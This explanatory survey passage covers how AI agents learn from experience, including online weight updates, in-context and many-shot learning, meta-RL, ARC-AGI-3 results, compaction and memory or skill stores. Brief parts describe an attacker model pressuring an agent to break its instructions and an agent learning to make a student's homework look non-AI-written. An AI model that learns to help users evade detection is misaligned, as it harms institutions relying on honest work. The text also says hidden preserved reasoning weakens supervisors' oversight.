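Fallah and colleagues combined several of these methods in a prototype that learns while deployed. One processor runs the agent while another trains a small set of added weights, and the system loads the new weights into the running agent when they are ready. The agent gets only one attempt at each task, so the system can't use GRPO. Instead, it keeps recent attempts in a replay buffer and reuses each one in several updates.

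They tested the system on 100 conversations in which the agent had to obey complex instructions while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its tactics as the agent improved. Before any learning, the attacks reduced the agent's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

| Method | Success on conversations not yet seen | Final success on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
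| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final score includes conversations the agent had already learned from, so the first column better measures what would carry over to new work. Even by that measure, SDPO did more than twice as well as in-context learning. It also forgot roughly half as much.

Replaying earlier attempts was essential but could make training unstable. With a simpler RL method, performance improved as the system kept each attempt for up to 25 updates, but became unstable at 50 because the model had by then changed too much from the one that produced the attempts. With SDPO, performance stayed stable at 50 updates. The experiment used one model with 8 billion weights and one kind of task, and an automatic judge evaluated every conversation. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype.

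*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent from its user's replies. A judging model uses each reply to rate the agent's previous action as good, bad or neither. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judging model also turns the correction into a hint for a self-distillation teacher. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples.

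The agent worked for three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply met a user's preferences three times in a row. With a separate model for each user, it needed an average of 15 sessions, about the same as two systems that stored notes without changing the model's weights. With one model shared by all three users, it needed about 10, while the note-taking systems still needed nearly 15.

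Sharing helped here partly because the users' wishes were compatible. Nobody wanted the brief grading that the assistant disliked. If two people want opposite things from the same job, a shared model has to identify which of them it is serving or compromise between them. Separate models for each user avoid this conflict, but each learns from much less data, and the operator has to store and test every user's weights. The student's request also shows that user satisfaction is an incomplete measure of success, since a school would probably object to what the agent learned.

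In another simulation, Kleine Buening and colleagues switched a user's preference from short, casual answers to detailed, professional ones after 250 interactions. The model soon adapted its answers to match.

### Delay, cost and who benefits

Cursor retrains its models frequently, but each released version stays fixed while people use it. A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning may get a slightly different model that afternoon, after Cursor has tested it. In the systems built by Fallah and Wang and their colleagues, the agent's weights change while it works, without a separate release.

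| System | Delay before an update | Main costs | Who gets the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Data collection, training and frequent releases | Tab users |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | The same, plus regression tests for every version | Users of the Auto setting |
| Fallah and colleagues | During service, once enough attempts accumulate | A second processor for training and a judge for each task | Everyone who uses that copy |
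| Wang and colleagues | After 16 samples | A training server and a model that judges replies | One user, or everyone who shares the model |
| Hübotter and colleagues, single problems | After each batch of 16 attempts | Up to thousands of attempts at one problem | Whoever needs that solution |

Many developers release updates much less often than Cursor. GitHub, for example, shipped "several major model updates" to its next-edit model between its launch and a later report on its training. A slower schedule leaves more time for testing, but users face the same mistakes for longer.

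*In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks the loss of existing tests and approvals as a larger burden of an update than computing. *Learning on the Job* (2026) judges the total cost of updating weights too high for many organisations.

A large developer can spread these costs over many customers and run a specialised model cheaply. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task on one set of coding tests, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. This saving reflects all of Composer's training, including the simulated part, so it can't be credited to learning from users.

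Frequent retraining gives every user, even someone who installs the editor that day, a model that has learned from many others. It does less for a customer with unusual needs, whose corrections are a tiny part of each batch. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but a small firm's interactions would provide far fewer than the billions of tokens that go into a round of Composer's training. Such a firm would depend much more on methods that learn from written corrections, which researchers have so far tested mostly on small models and simulated users.

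## Few-shot learning within the context window

A firm that can't retrain a model can still put its own examples in the model's context window. This requires no training, and the firm can undo the effect by deleting the examples. The approach became prominent with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. At the time, adapting a model to a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead gave GPT-3 an instruction, some solved cases and a new case to complete. Its window of 2,048 tokens typically had room for 10 to 100 examples.

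On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as fit in its context window. On most tasks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one from its training data.

### Inferring the task

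Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued for recognition. When GPT-3 reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gives the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies in its training text often move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of passage it is reading, and it can use the same ability to infer what a list of examples has in common:

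p(answer | context) = Σ p(answer | task, context) × p(task | context)

The sum runs over every task that the context might be an instance of. Suppose a model initially assigns a 10% probability to "state the nationality" and 90% to "state the occupation". If each example is ten times as likely under the first task, it multiplies the odds in favour of nationality by ten. The probability of nationality rises to 53% after one example, 92% after two and 99% after three, so further examples can add very little.

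Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor makes as few errors as possible once it has enough examples, provided the task is sufficiently distinct from the alternatives. The proof assumes that a simple statistical process generated the training text and that this text already contained the task. Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind learned from context, and the hidden themes in the text were crucial to this learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large language models.

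If this account is right, a few examples should be enough when a job resembles something in the training data. The context can also supply facts that are new to the model, such as that electronics prices are in cents, because relying on an earlier statement is a familiar pattern. A job whose rules resemble nothing in the training data is a harder test of few-shot learning.

### From ten examples to thousands

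Later models had room for far more examples in the prompt, and supplying that many is called many-shot prompting. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on sorting short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets.

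The choice of examples matters a great deal when there are only a few. On the bank questions, choosing an example that resembled the new question beat choosing one at random by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples in context, the advantage was only 4.9 points. Fine-tuning usually needed more data to match the accuracy of in-context learning, but on most datasets it did best with many more examples than the window could hold.

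Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy hardly fell when the model processed each example alongside only a few neighbours, as long as it could draw on all the examples to answer the new question. This suggests that the model mostly looks up relevant examples and does little to combine them into a general rule. But grouping 1,169 examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points compared with mixing them. An agent's history may also be grouped, since similar jobs often arrive together.

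The gains from adding examples eventually level off. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving on the bank questions at 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all. On hard science questions, a larger model stopped improving after four examples with written-out reasoning. Examples made little difference to translation between well-documented languages. For languages with little training text, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that most of the benefit came from the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, and that translation quality fell as the examples approached the context window's limit.

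Bertsch and colleagues found almost no harm from extra examples, but they mostly tested classification tasks, in which the model can match a new case to an old one. Extra examples seem to do more harm on problems that require long reasoning. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing randomly chosen examples with longer ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the length of the context and to examples that distracted the model from the problem.

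### Networks trained to learn

Many-shot prompting uses examples that someone has already solved. An agent in an unfamiliar job must learn mainly from its own attempts, many of which will fail. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a network on many different tasks so that it gets better at learning a new one from its own attempts.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries internal signals called activations from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last action and reward as well as the new observation. It kept its activations across several attempts at one task, and the researchers cleared them before giving it a different task. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all attempts at a task, so the network could do well only by using early attempts to find out what kind of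 task it faced. Learning therefore happens slowly in the weights, across thousands of tasks, and quickly in the activations, within each task.

One test used a row of levers, each of which gave a reward with its own fixed, unknown probability. With ten levers and 100 pulls, random choice earned a total reward of about 50, the trained network earned 83.5, and the Gittins index, a mathematical method designed for such problems, earned 82.8. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of a better strategy than the one the slow RL had found.

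### Algorithm Distillation, step by step

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train such a network by imitation alone. One of the paper's tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a 9-by-9 grid with one goal square. The agent can't see the goal and knows only its own position. It has 20 steps per attempt and earns a reward of 1 for each step it is on the goal.

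1. The researchers choose many versions of the task, each with the goal in a different place. They train a separate agent on each with an ordinary RL algorithm, starting from random movement and continuing until it does well.
2. They save each agent's whole training history, which is a long list of observations, actions and rewards. The early attempts in a history are clumsy and the late ones are good. For Dark Room and a related task they collected 2,000 histories.
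3. They cut out stretches that span several attempts and train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch. Training minimises −Σ log P(action | history, current observation).
4. They put the transformer in a room with a new goal and an empty context. It acts, and its observations, actions and rewards fill the context. Its weights stay fixed.

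The agents in the saved histories keep getting better. To predict the next action accurately, the transformer has to infer from the context how much the agent has learned so far and what a slightly better agent would do next. In a new room, the context contains the transformer's own history, so predicting the next action improves its own behaviour.

The researchers trained another transformer only on the behaviour of agents that had finished learning. In most tests it failed to explore or improve, since its training data contained no examples of improvement. When they gave both transformers a record of mediocre play to start from, the one trained on finished agents stayed at roughly that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved to nearly optimal play.

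The context also had to cover two to four attempts for near-optimal learning to appear, because in a shorter context the transformer couldn't compare one attempt with another. A version with a hidden key and a hidden door had 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training but learned to solve most of the others.

The network also learned from fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from each history, so the network learned to imitate an agent that improved faster than the original. Behdin and colleagues considered it an open question whether a finite context can support exploration and credit assignment. These experiments show that it can in small tasks with short attempts. Laskin and colleagues name long attempts as the main obstacle, because several have to fit in the context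 together.

DeepMind's AdA applied meta-RL to a much wider range of tasks. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the agent practised in simulated three-dimensional worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a new object appear. The agent had to experiment to discover these rules, and it kept its memory when the world reset after 10 to 40 seconds.

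AdA trained with one to six trials per task. In tests it kept improving with up to 13 trials, and extra trials raised its score on more than 80% of unfamiliar tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although the humans had to play with a display lag. It failed a task that required using one object to push another, which was extremely rare in its training worlds. The single-player version needed 100 billion training steps. Its memory was still cleared between tasks, so it kept a general ability to learn but not what it had learned about any particular world.

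### Language agents that explore

A language model already learns from context to some extent, but ordinary RL gives it little reason to explore, because each attempt earns only its own reward. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. The first attempt's actions earned credit for later results:

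G = r₁ + 0.6r₂ + 0.36r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from the three attempts. If the agent loses its first attempt at a game of Minesweeper but discovers enough to win the second, the first attempt earns 0.6 instead of the 0 it would earn under ordinary RL.

The researchers compared this training with the best of four standard RL methods, using the same number of practice attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent had solved by its first, second and third attempt.

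| Task | Ordinary RL | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

The agent trained by ordinary RL hardly benefited from trying again. The meta-RL agent learned more from its failures, but it did worse on the first attempt in two of the three tasks. That tradeoff is bad for jobs where the first attempt counts, such as issuing a refund. Meta-RL training also took about twice as long, because each attempt had to wait for the previous one to finish.

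Meta-RL raised the success rate on two kinds of household task that neither agent had practised, from 58.1% to 81.0% on one and from 36.0% to 50.2% on the other. The agents did best when they kept only their reflections. On Minesweeper, they solved 80.5% of games by the third attempt with only reflections, 69.5% with only the full record of earlier attempts, and 74.4% with both. Jiang and colleagues think the reflections gave more focused guidance.

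*MAGE* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) trains language agents in a similar way but rewards only the final attempt, so they can explore in earlier attempts without penalty. It also trains them against a varied population of other agents so that they learn to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, which measures how quickly an agent learns unfamiliar games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test has 135 games, 25 of them public and the rest private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It isn't given instructions or told the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine lessons from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made each game different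 from existing video games and the others in the test.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solved them all.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs, including those it spends exploring:

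level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among people who finished the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as h scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Since h leaves out everyone who failed the level, 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

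When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 recorded runs. Most often, a model noticed the effect of a single action but didn't work out how the game operated. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

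The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout, so it wasted its actions. We would expect this kind of failure from Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, because a model that doesn't know the right task settles on the closest one it knows.

In a third kind of failure, the one most relevant to learning from experience, early success reinforces a mistake. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept applying its theory and never recovered.

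### What changed when the model kept its reasoning

The harness caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

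GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, nearly reached the maximum score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on 55 private games. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long histories. "Effort" in the table is the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

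| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning preserved | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It recorded rules, positions and plans in its notes, using its own shorthand. In one game it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell controlled a rotation.

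By November, several models had similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Cheaper models still scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, at 2.82%.

These results show that the best models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment from their own actions, with fixed weights and less experience than most people need. Performance also depends heavily on what stays in context. With the same weights and games, scores under the two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest, which suggests that much of its effort under the standard harness went into rediscovering what it had already learned.

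The comparison doesn't measure gain, because the standard harness also let the model keep notes, and nobody ran the later levels without the earlier ones. The games also differ from a long job in some important ways. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a single observation can establish a rule permanently. Each game has a fixed goal, rules that don't change over time, and a definite end, and the agent knows it has succeeded when it completes a level.

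Most people who finished a game did so within minutes, so ARC-AGI-3 also can't show whether an agent's knowledge accumulates over months. The designers made the games to differ from one another, so an agent gains little from remembering the previous one. By contrast, an accountant who has done 99 sets of books should find the next one easier.

### How much work fits in a window

Suppose an agent handles 20 tasks a day, and each adds 30,000 tokens of instructions, actions and results to its context. That is 600,000 tokens a day, so a window of a million tokens fills up on the second day, after 33 tasks. A window of 200,000 tokens fills up during the seventh task. Over a year of 250 working days, the agent would accumulate 150 million tokens, enough to fill the larger window 150 times.

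A larger window helps. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared versions of Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and a million tokens on 42 long tasks. Both could also save files and use compaction. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. The advantage was steady but fairly small for a window five times as large.

A model may also overlook material in its window. A transformer gives every earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 100%. Suppose one relevant token gets 1,000 times as much attention as any irrelevant one. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens it gets half the attention, but among a million it gets only 0.1%. Real models have many attention mechanisms in parallel and can learn to focus much more sharply than this, so the effect is usually milder. OpenAI describes the harm from a fuller window as slight.

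Rereading the context for each action can become expensive before the window is full. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input. Suppose a task takes 40 actions and adds 30,000 tokens to the context. If the agent starts with an empty context, the model reads an average of about 15,000 tokens per action, or 600,000 for the task, which costs $6. If the window is already nearly full, the model reads almost a million tokens per action, and the same task costs nearly $400. Software can store the processed form of the earlier text and reuse it, which makes rereading much cheaper. But as Bertsch and colleagues point out, long contexts remain expensive because the model still has to attend to all of that text as it produces each new word.

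Compaction reduces this cost and makes room for new work, but it has to discard most of the detail. A 10,000-token summary of a million tokens is 1% as long as the original, and the model has to choose what to include before future tasks arrive. In the database job, a summary might keep the rule about cents but omit which product group it applied to.

Losing text isn't always harmful. Short reflections worked well in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, and so did compaction in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent may need to remember only a few rules and its current position. But an office job may involve hundreds of small exceptions that each matter only a few times a year, and repeated summaries could gradually erase them. If every compaction has a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, the chance that it survives 20 compactions is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 20 tasks a day, the agent would reach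 20 compactions in about seven weeks. The 95% is only an illustration, and the true rate would depend on the model and on how unusual the detail was.

The harness that gave Astra its best scores also makes it harder to check what the agent has learned. A supervisor can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, just as they can't read OpenAI's encrypted summaries. They would have to infer from the agent's actions whether it had understood the rules or had succeeded with a mistaken theory, as Opus 4.7 did.

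## Notes, skills and memory stores that outlast one session

An agent that has to remember hundreds of small exceptions can write them in a memory store outside its context window and retrieve the few it needs. Letta, a company that builds agents with this kind of memory, says it has advantages over training because people can read what the agent has learned, restore an earlier version if a change makes it worse, and give the same notes to a different model. Writing a note also doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting in the network. But a note helps only if the agent records the right lesson, finds it again and follows it.

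### From an attempt to a lesson

In *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Sarukkai and Zhang describe a loop in which an agent attempts a task, a verifier checks the result, and the system stores successes and retrieves them for later tasks. Many systems also extract a short lesson from each attempt, and some revise old entries.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
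| Act | A task and any retrieved notes | A record of actions and results | The attempt never reveals the useful fact |
| Judge | The record and any feedback | A verdict of success or failure | A false success becomes an example to copy |
| Extract | The record and the verdict | A short lesson | A lesson from one case is too broad or too narrow |
| Store | The lesson | An entry that the system can search for | Entries repeat or contradict one another |
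| Retrieve | A new task | A few entries, added to the context | The search misses the right entry |
| Revise or delete | Old entries and new evidence | A corrected store | A rule stays after it stops being true |

Suppose question 2 in the database job asks for the average price of headphones. The agent averages the "prc" column, gets 4599 and answers $4,599, which the grader marks wrong. The model rereads the record, works out the mistake and stores a note: "Electronics prices are in the column prc, in whole cents. Divide by 100." Question 9 is about the most expensive camera. The harness finds this note and adds it to the context, so the agent needs only one query.

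If the model had instead written "prices are in cents", the agent would also have divided office-product prices by 100, even though those are in dollars.

The search can also miss a good note. Most systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and compare two texts a and b by

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is close to 1 when the texts are about similar things. Working out which product group is cheapest on average requires the rule about cents, but the question mentions neither electronics nor cents, so other notes may score higher.

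Three early systems each developed part of this loop. In Reflexion (2023), an agent wrote a reflection on a failed attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft, saved working programs as skills to run later. ExpeL (2024) drew general insights from trial and error and applied them to new tasks. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises Reflexion and similar methods for building context for a single interaction, which keeps knowledge from accumulating over the long term.

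### Keeping whole attempts as examples

An agent can skip the extraction step and reuse its own successes. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave a GPT-4o-mini agent 4 to 18 human-written examples and a set of training tasks. Whenever the agent succeeded at a task, the system saved the goal, the plan and every observation, thought and action. At each later decision, the agent retrieved the six or ten most similar examples. The test environment reported whether each attempt had succeeded, so the agent didn't have to judge its own work.

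| Success on new tasks | Human examples only | All successes kept | Selected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks described in text | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| Database queries | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Combining elements to make new ones | 55% | 64% | 69% |

Keeping every success helped about as much as giving the original agent two or three tries at each task. Most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the training tasks.

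Some of the saved successes were bad examples. An attempt can succeed despite a poor decision, and an agent that copies the decision may fail elsewhere. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each example e by what happened when the agent used it:

Q(e) = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times it retrieved the example during that task. An example that the agent retrieved six times during one successful task and twice during one failed task scores 6/8, or 0.75. But an example retrieved mostly during easy tasks will score high whether or not it helps.

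For the results in the last column, the researchers ran five stores in parallel, periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, and finally kept the highest-scoring example for each task. This took five times as many model calls during training but no extra calls on later tasks.

They also fine-tuned the model on the selected examples. This improved results more than retrieval did on household tasks (23 points against 20) and on combining elements (19 against 14), but less on database queries (4 against 7).

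### Writing lessons from success and failure

Complete records are long, and a failed one is a poor example to imitate. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, had agents turn both kinds of attempt into short lessons:

1. After each task, the agent's own model reads the record and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer.
2. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success, it explains what worked. After a failure, it explains how to avoid the mistake.
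3. The system adds the lessons to the store and files them under an embedding of the original request. It never merges or deletes any.
4. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier one and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

In one test, a shopper asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, the agent went through the full order history and found the right date.

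The lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3% on 684 tasks in WebArena, a test that uses working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The agents also needed fewer steps. In a separate measurement, the total amount of text processed rose by only about 4%, including the judging and the writing of lessons.

The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Its errors seem to have done little harm. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, success rates were similar, although a perfect judge gave the best result. This may be because advice such as "check the full history" can be sound even if the model misjudged the attempt that prompted it. Errors would probably do more harm when the model is recording specific facts. *ReasoningBank*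 also calls for lessons that apply beyond a particular website or request, so it might leave out the rule about cents, which is useful only in one database.

Adding lessons from failures to lessons from successes raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. Without memory, the rate was 39.0%.

### A playbook that the model can't rewrite

Another approach collects all the lessons in one document that goes into the agent's context. If a model rewrites the whole document after each task, a single rewrite can erase most of it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in an earlier system called Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 updates, its notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

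Their method, ACE, makes small changes to the playbook instead. The playbook is a list of separate entries, each with an ID and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. As the agent works, it marks the entries that prove useful or harmful. A second component reads the attempt and draws lessons, and a third turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the list, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates, so the language model never rewrites the full playbook.

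Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated email, file and other applications. The average score was 42.4% without a playbook and 57.2% with one that ACE had built from training tasks without access to the correct solutions. Giving ACE those solutions raised the average only to 59.4%, probably because whether the code runs or crashes is already useful feedback.

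ACE did worse without reliable feedback. In one financial test, a model must label terms in company filings with one of 139 categories, and a wrong label produces no error message. When ACE built its playbook during the test, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answer provided after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% without it. ACE also did much worse in an independent test by Asawa and colleagues.

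Caching makes a long playbook cheaper to use. In one test, 92% of the input came from a cache of already processed text, which cut the input bill by 83%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise its procedure for building the context as well as the context itself. The paper reports that this method needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE and produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

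### Improving instructions by trial and error

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared learning in text directly with reinforcement learning. GEPA improves a system's prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. It keeps a pool of candidates and works as follows:

1. It picks a candidate and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. A model reads the current prompt, the record of each attempt, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. It then writes a revised prompt.
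3. If the revision does better on the same tasks, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.
4. GEPA chooses the next candidate from those with the best score on at least one validation task, after discarding any that others make redundant. A candidate that leads on more tasks has a higher chance of selection.

The last rule preserves partial discoveries. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, while prompt B solves only task 3. A method that always improved the prompt with the highest average score would ignore B and lose whatever it contains about task 3. Across four of the tests, GEPA averaged 61.3% with this rule and 54.9% when it always chose the best prompt so far.

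The next table compares GEPA with GRPO, the RL method described earlier. Both used the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each test.

| Test | Before learning | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
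| Using an outside model without exposing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tests. Agrawal and colleagues report that it used up to 35 times fewer attempts, counting only those it made before finding its best prompt. In total, it used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts.

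RL did better on the competition problems. GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where a written procedure could help. For questions that need several documents, its prompt included advice to use the second search to look for missing information instead of repeating the original question. Such advice may help less with hard mathematics. GRPO training runs can also use hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from limited experience than about the highest score RL can reach.

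Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts that GEPA developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. However, GEPA needs a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and Letta points out that it optimises the context for one kind of task and doesn't carry lessons through an open-ended series of different ones. An operator could rerun it periodically on recent work.

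### Skill files in coding agents

Commercial coding agents mostly use simpler stores, such as Claude Code's instruction files and saved notes. Many agents also use skills, which are structured text files that describe when to use them, the steps to follow and the knowledge the agent needs, sometimes with a script attached. Anthropic introduced the format and released it as an open standard. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, GitHub, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw have adopted it.

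In a study by Zhong and colleagues, people wrote much better skills than models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 20 kinds of task, including filling in court forms and fixing security bugs. It solved 10% of cases with no skill, 74.5% with skills written by people and 27% to 31% with skills written by models. The range covers four writing methods, each averaged over six models. The best combination of model and method closed only about 45% of the gap between no skill and human-written skills. The researchers had selected tasks that were hard without a skill and solvable with a human one, so the human skills would probably help less on ordinary work.

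The models wrote each skill from a single example, but the skills worked about as well on new cases as on the original. They failed more often because they left out essential steps or because the agent didn't use them than because they were based on one example. In a small follow-up on office tasks, using three examples instead of one lowered accuracy from 57% to 23%, apparently because the skills became too general to be useful. One method, adapted from Anthropic's Skill Creator, produced the skills that the agent used most often but had the lowest average accuracy. On file management and command-line tasks, the agent did worse on average with skills from any of the four methods than with none.

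Revision helped when it brought in new information. In a follow-up experiment, one model revised its skills over four rounds on office tasks. When it used only its own review, it improved briefly and then declined sharply. When it could question a teacher with access to the human-written skill, it improved in every round. In the main experiment, which had fewer rounds, the teacher didn't raise average accuracy.

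### When a correct note becomes wrong

After the reorganisation, the note about electronics prices still points the agent to the old price column. The next question about a camera closely resembles the one that retrieved the note before, so the search will find the note again. *PACMI* (2026) identifies the problem that a memory can be out of date and still highly relevant to the question.

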